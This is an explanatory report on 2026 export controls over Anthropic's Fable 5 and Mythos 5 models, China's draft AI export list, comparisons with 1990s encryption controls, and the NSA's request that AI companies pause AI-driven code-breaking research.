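- Officials would get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
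- Anthropic would quickly report serious ways around its safeguards and share its fixes for testing.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have prevented much of the dispute in June. But by Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, and the companies writing the scale all sell models, so a government that used it would need to check their scores.

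The formal control ended on 30 June, but some of its effects continued. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, under which exports of Mythos no longer needed a licence, even to foreigners inside the United States. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations the government had approved, and was still coordinating with officials about access for others, including Project Glasswing's partners abroad. A foreign hospital or power company might therefore have kept waiting for American approval that the law no longer required.

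In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications get, and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself, through CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

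Kessler also said developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignore the June executive order. This leaves developers much less free to decline the voluntary process. At the government's request, OpenAI had already given its next models first to a small group of partners, and it complained that such reviews were not sustainable. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

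The companies that called the White House on 11 and 12 June influenced a decision affecting a model that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its users had no comparable way to take part, and most learned of the decision when the model stopped working.

### Users and governments abroad

The order applied to American allies as well as rivals. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, so those who newly lost access were mainly people in friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. Axios reported uncertainty among allies, whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the order its British staff would have needed a licence to keep using the model.

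Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers. The 2018 export law made the case harder to win because it shields such decisions from much of the usual court review of government agencies. The order also lasted only 18 days, and courts rarely finish a case in that time.

Other customers had to find substitutes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every tool that relied on the two models, check which foreign employees had access to them, and prepare to switch. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Mozilla, Meta and other companies signed an open letter around the time of Kimi K3's release, in which they argued that open models support customers' control and national sovereignty. Nvidia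 was also promoting its own business, since it sells chips to anyone who runs such models. But foreign governments had already seen the risk of depending on a model they did not control when the best American model became unavailable overnight.

### When using a model counts as an export

When somebody in Toronto used Fable 5 on an American server, the weights stayed in the United States and only the answer left. Lutnick's order therefore depended on treating access itself as an export, and access by a foreigner in California as a deemed export, a concept that officials had applied to technical knowledge in the 1990s.

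Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds little precedent for controlling remote access to AI models. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests, but only weakly, that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

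Lutnick cited two powers. The first lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The second lets BIS require a licence when something might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking capabilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to apply such a power to every foreigner in the world.

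Just Security had published a narrower theory before the order. Export law already covers technical information about weapons and some civilian technology, whoever or whatever produces it. If a model gives a foreigner such information, the answer may be an illegal export. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. In at least one category, each model produced information that probably required an export licence, though nobody built anything to check whether the information was accurate.

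On this theory the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access. It could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Developers would find it very hard to comply, because classifying one technical document can take an expert hours and a popular model writes millions of answers a day. An answer that is legal to give a Canadian may also be illegal to give a Russian. Compliance is easier inside a laboratory, because an employer knows its workers' nationalities and can log what they ask, as universities and defence companies already do.

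Under the narrower of the two theories, a Canadian could ask Fable 5 for a recipe but not for a controlled design. Under Lutnick's order, Anthropic needed a licence to give them even the recipe. The order also gave hosting companies a reason to demand proof of nationality from everyone, so Americans could have lost their anonymity too if it had stayed in force longer.

Reddie sees a general shift from controlling things to controlling their use. Companies then have to watch their customers, guess their intentions, and step in when they suspect misuse. Governments gain influence without hiring anyone to do this work. The companies, meanwhile, make decisions about the public that the public cannot easily inspect.

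### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

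The American and Chinese measures thus control different things.

| Measure | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Publishing weights | Foreigners using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence for the strongest closed models | No licence | Not covered |
| US order, June 2026 | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic had not published them | Licence |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Licence for listed technologies | Exempt if already public, otherwise a simplified licence | Exempt |

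The exemption for hosted use suits a government that wants Chinese companies to sell AI abroad while it keeps authority over the models. Foreign users get access, but the government could later withdraw it. The simplified licence may matter more because, if it applies to new releases, as the wording suggests, officials could stop a strong model from becoming public. Airbnb, for example, could keep the Qwen models it already had, but its access to later ones would depend partly on the Chinese government.

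Before the draft appeared, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* had described official hints that China might treat more capable open models differently from weaker ones. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

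### Does encryption show that such controls must fail?

Export controls in the 1990s delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption, and a government that only wants a delay might consider that a success. People who oppose controls on AI often cite the same period as evidence that controls fail, because PGP spread worldwide anyway and the government eventually gave up.

The RAND report by Vermeer compares AI with encryption. Both have civilian and military uses, and both are software that people can copy. But governments developed encryption before businesses adopted it, while companies have led the development of AI. AI probably also poses a greater danger to national security, which strengthens the case for controls but doesn't make them easier to enforce.

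Vermeer argues that controls on encryption worked best while officials, academics and companies broadly agreed on them, and broke down as that agreement faded. He also argues that controls that depend on stopping people from copying software or weights are unreliable, so policymakers should be wary of them. He does not claim that all controls on AI must fail. Elsewhere in the report, he suggests that AI could come to resemble nuclear technology if it is very dangerous, expensive to make, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor.

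Hosted models are the clearest exception to what happened with encryption. American officials could not disable PGP once it was on a foreign computer. Fable 5 stopped working for everyone less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and nobody outside Anthropic had a copy. The order worked because one company ran the model and obeyed the law, so activists could not have kept it available.

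The order would have become less effective over time, however. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online 34 days after it was issued, so foreigners who wanted a strong general model would soon have had one. A match for Fable 5's hacking skills would probably have taken longer. Rivals may also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers. The House chairmen accuse Chinese developers of doing this, but SiliconANGLE reports no evidence that K3 learned from Mythos.

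AI also differs from PGP in needing scarce chips. Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, while a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 good chips busy for most of a year. Jamestown Foundation cites an estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so the same run would need about 40,000 Huawei chips and the factories to make them. Governments can count, inspect and tax chips, and may soon be able to check where they are. Smugglers still get some through, but each chip adds only a little computing power and can't be copied across a whole country as PGP could.

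The American government has not always wanted to use this advantage. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses to export certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. The advantage may also be temporary. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability really falls a thousandfold in five years, a developer could then do the work of 10,000 of today's chips with the equivalent of ten. Vermeer warns that controls on equipment may not work once people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

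The comparison with encryption is close for published weights because copies spread quickly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes, and nobody could recall them even if a court upheld a ban. The 1990s rulings that treated code as speech would encourage anyone who wanted to challenge a ban. But they are less useful for weights than for source code, because programmers read code to learn from each other and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way.

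Export controls on AI models may also repeat the economic harm of export limits on encryption, which sent some foreign customers to companies outside the United States. Vermeer advises governments not to set national security against their own industry in this way. A customer who lost Fable 5 in June had the same reason to look elsewhere. Moving to downloaded weights would also free that customer from the control that had worked so well on 12 June, so each use of that control gives customers a reason to make the move.

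## AI code-breaking and the request to pause it, 2026

Lutnick's order in June cut people off from models that Anthropic had already built. In the autumn the US National Security Agency (NSA) intervened at an earlier stage, asking AI companies to pause research into code-breaking because their unreleased models had begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects most websites, messages and payments. Hardly anyone outside a few companies and governments knows what those weaknesses are, though they could affect almost everyone.

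### What a mathematical weakness is

Guessing keys requires enough computers but no weakness in the cipher. Exploiting a programming mistake, like the flaw Mythos found in wolfSSL, doesn't require one either, and a patch ends the attack. A mathematical weakness in the cipher gives attackers a shortcut that works against every program using it, however carefully written. Users then have to choose longer keys or switch to another method, which can take years. Neither step protects messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

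A well-known shortcut works on the small example of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. The eavesdropper sees the number 8 and wants to know which power of 5 leaves that remainder when divided by 23. Trying every power could take 22 attempts. This way takes fewer than ten steps:

1. List the remainders of 5^0, 5^1, 5^2, 5^3 and 5^4, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4.
2. Work out how to divide by 5^5. Its remainder is 20, and 20 × 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so multiplying by 15 has the same effect as dividing by 5^5.
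3. Multiply 8 by 15 to get 120, which leaves a remainder of 5.
4. Find 5 on the list, where it is 5^1. The 8 was therefore 5^5 × 5^1, and Alice's secret number is 6.

The work grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible secrets. That saves little when there are 22, but it reduces 2^256 possibilities to about 2^128 steps. The same square-root relationship holds for elliptic curves, which use points on a curve in place of remainders. Cryptographers therefore say that a 256-bit curve such as P-256, one of the most common on the internet, offers 128 bits of security.

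Its designers allowed for this shortcut, but not for a better one. The effect of a better one would depend on how many bits of security it left. The table assumes that each machine takes a trillion steps a second.

| Security left | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10^19 years | 10^13 years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | Two weeks |
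| 64 bits | Seven months | 18 seconds |

Public-key encryption depends on unproven mathematical assumptions that no shortcut exists for breaking it. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might overturn these assumptions. People trust them because mathematicians have attacked them for decades without success, but AI can now make many more attempts.

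### HAWK and the mystery of the seeds

HAWK was a method of making digital signatures and a candidate for a US standard. In July Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

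Halving a key's strength in bits is much worse than halving the attacker's work. A key meant to give 128 bits of security would give only 64, moving it from the top row of the table to the bottom. HAWK was not yet in use, so Anthropic could publish the attack and the designers could drop the method without exposing anyone. Browsers, bank cards and phones all over the world use P-256, so nobody could withdraw it in a day.

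In October another Anthropic model answered an old question about P-256 itself. NIST had published it in 2000 with several other curves. Each curve came from putting an arbitrary number, or seed, through a hash function, which should have prevented anyone from choosing the result. But the NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain them. If the agency had known of a weakness in one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until it got a weak curve. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) cites Dual_EC as a good reason to have suspected this.

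According to cryptographers' lore, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing English sentences that he later forgot. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the procedure to check this. He had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and Anthropic's team gave the $36,864 prize to the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt.

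This makes a planted weakness much less plausible. Someone searching for weak curves could have tried many starting times, but some starting times produced several of the published curves in a row, which would be unusual for such a search. One still unexplained rule rejected about half of the otherwise valid seeds, but that allows far too little choice to find a rare weakness. The answer covers only how the NSA picked these curves, not whether all curves of this size are weaker than people thought.

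### Replacing the old ciphers

Governments already planned to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms quickly. His method uses the fact that if you divide successive powers of 5 by a fixed number, the remainders eventually repeat, and a quantum computer can quickly find the length of that cycle. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to threaten the ciphers in use.

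Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that have no known pattern of this kind. The main new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them is like solving equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Suppose x and y are secret, and someone publishes the remainders of 3x + 5y and 8x + 2y on division by 23, each wrong by up to one. To eliminate y, an attacker can double the first, multiply the second by five, and subtract. But this also multiplies the errors, so the result may be wrong by up to seven in either direction, which leaves 15 of the 23 remainders possible. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow until the attacker can learn nothing from the result.

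A shortcut for elliptic curves therefore need not work on lattices, but lattices can have their own weaknesses. HAWK also used lattices, and on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some "structured" lattices, whose regular form allows shorter keys. The MIT cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, notes that threatening current systems would take quantum resources of astronomical proportions. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. NIST says it remains confident in them, and they are still the best replacement available, but organisations should expect to change ciphers again one day. The NSA therefore tells them to buy equipment that can switch ciphers.

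An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. An agency that finished in 2035 would leave nine more years of messages that others could record and decrypt later. NSA officials say adversaries are already collecting such messages. Some devices also have a built-in key for checking updates, and an owner who can't replace that key may have to replace the whole device.

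### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making much faster progress than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

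The first public sign that AI companies were holding back code-breaking work came on 30 November, when The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution might break cryptography. In an extract in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Chen warns that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Anthropic has been holding back such work since October, and Google's almost stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

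On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the warning. Nobody said which ciphers the discoveries affected. The next day *The New York Times* reported the request to pause, which the NSA had made weeks earlier.

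Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December, which did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

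VandeHei's article and the Reuters story followed on 6 December. Reuters added that the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules for future work. Under the proposal, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers.

### Where the accounts conflict

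Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. On the same day, VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all three had. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *Times* named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the NSA would let a small team continue if it coordinated closely with the agency. A company with such a team could fairly describe its work as either paused or continuing, so some of the disagreement may be over wording.

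It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. Most accounts describe a request, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes a shutdown that the NSA has already imposed. Reuters could not find out whether the proposed rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's position is unclear too. On Saturday it joined Anthropic in citing Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. In a podcast interview released on Sunday, Altman said that who sees such work, and when, was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

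The largest disagreement is about what the models found:

- Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, studied which ciphers the NSA told operators to remove. In Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, he infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His list includes Curve25519, which Daniel Bernstein designed without the NSA, so suspicious seeds could not be the cause.
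- Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk, as Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports. He later retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.
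- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

The NSA does not say in its guidance that any cipher has failed. It lists only ciphers that it does not currently approve for national security systems, and it even suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Still, most of these accounts could be true at the same time. If somebody has found a way to reduce the security of P-256 from 128 bits to 100, a cryptographer would call it broken, Joyce could reasonably urge calm, and the companies could deny any immediate threat. At 80 bits, a rich government might already be able to read selected messages.

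The best outside confirmation that the finding is real comes from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He told the *Financial Times*, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He saw no immediate threat.

### Should the research have stopped?

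VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. This is a reason to stop the research rather than just keep it secret, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been found. The danger is greater because replacing vulnerable ciphers is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and employ excellent engineers, but they still expect to need until 2027 to replace their own. Hospitals and small banks will probably take much longer. If the attack leaked before they finished, anyone able to afford the computing could use it against them for years.

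Goldwasser accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give people time to act, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. Modern ciphers are strong largely because people have spent decades openly trying to break them, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical idea. Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but it is not obvious that the company would profit from either policy.

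The recent discoveries support them. Two companies separately found weaknesses in the same few months, which suggests that a third could too. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret in the 1970s, and outsiders still discovered it independently within a few years. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to code-breaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. The gap in general models may not carry over to code-breaking, though, since a rival also has to look in the right place and spend enough on the search.

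Stopping also hurts defenders. NIST says it will soon set a faster timetable for retiring the old ciphers. To choose sensible dates, officials need to know whether RSA is weakening too and how much stronger the attacks could become. The companies best able to find out are not looking very hard. The case for a pause was therefore strongest in the summer, before anyone had warned the public. Now that everybody knows to switch ciphers, Goldwasser has the better argument, as long as the companies can keep the results from thieves.

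### Compared with the voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had similar worries in the early 1980s, when it reviewed papers that authors chose to send it.

In 1980 the knowledge came from a few dozen researchers, most of them in universities. To halt their work, the NSA would have had to persuade dozens of academics, who could turn to their universities and journals for support. In 2026 the knowledge came from companies with models that nobody else could use, and they passed it to the NSA, which briefed its British counterpart. Because so few companies have such models, a request to three of them could halt most of the leading work.

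In the 1980s, authors could publish unless they chose not to. When the NSF insisted on holding back Adleman's results, the delay was at most 60 days. The companies now keep attacks on ciphers in use secret by default, and they have set no date for ending that secrecy. They have a better excuse than the NSA had, since replacing a cipher takes far longer than patching a flawed program. Anthropic still published its lattice papers, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government, because the results threatened no current system.

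An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a five-member committee, whose decision was not binding either. No one has described a way to appeal the 2026 request. Under the proposed rules, the government might classify the work of foreign cryptographers at American companies and then forbid them to read it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on common ciphers, so an outside researcher, such as a student in the position of Merkle or Pohlig, might get no help from the best available tool.

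Outsiders could also check much more in the past. When Diffie and Hellman warned that a machine could search all the keys of the Data Encryption Standard in a day, the NSA replied that it would take 91 years, as the cr.yp.to blog (2022) recounts. Anyone who understood computers could examine both estimates, and in 1998 the EFF settled the dispute by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. Outsiders could check Anthropic's answer about the seeds just as well. For the December findings, they have had to compare lists of ciphers and interpret social media posts. The professors who designed the 1980s scheme could read the papers, though they too took the danger to national security largely on trust.

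### Deciding about a secret

The December warning was useful, since people can act on a warning without knowing the reason. The NSA issued it sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that the agency wanted to keep the weakness for its own eavesdropping. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency had already known about the weakness.

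People can't weigh the risks of obeying. Replacing ciphers in a hurry can break important systems, as the rushed patches of the autumn showed. A power company should plan and test the work carefully if P-256 still has 100 bits of security, but it may be right to start at once and accept some failures if P-256 has only 80. Without that number, the company has to trust an agency that also breaks codes. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that the scandal over that generator had strengthened the wish of some governments and companies to write their own standards, so many foreigners may not be willing to trust the agency. Meanwhile, the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply, and most sellers were acting on rumours.

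The public could still decide who keeps such a secret and for how long, without being told how to break P-256. Congress could require the companies to publish by a set date unless a court extends the delay. It could also give independent cryptographers clearances so that they can judge whether secrecy is still necessary. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

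But people first have to know there is something to decide, and for months they didn't. The request to pause became public only because someone told reporters. VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, writes that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet are unclear. Outsiders can't argue for or against those decisions because they don't know which models were involved.
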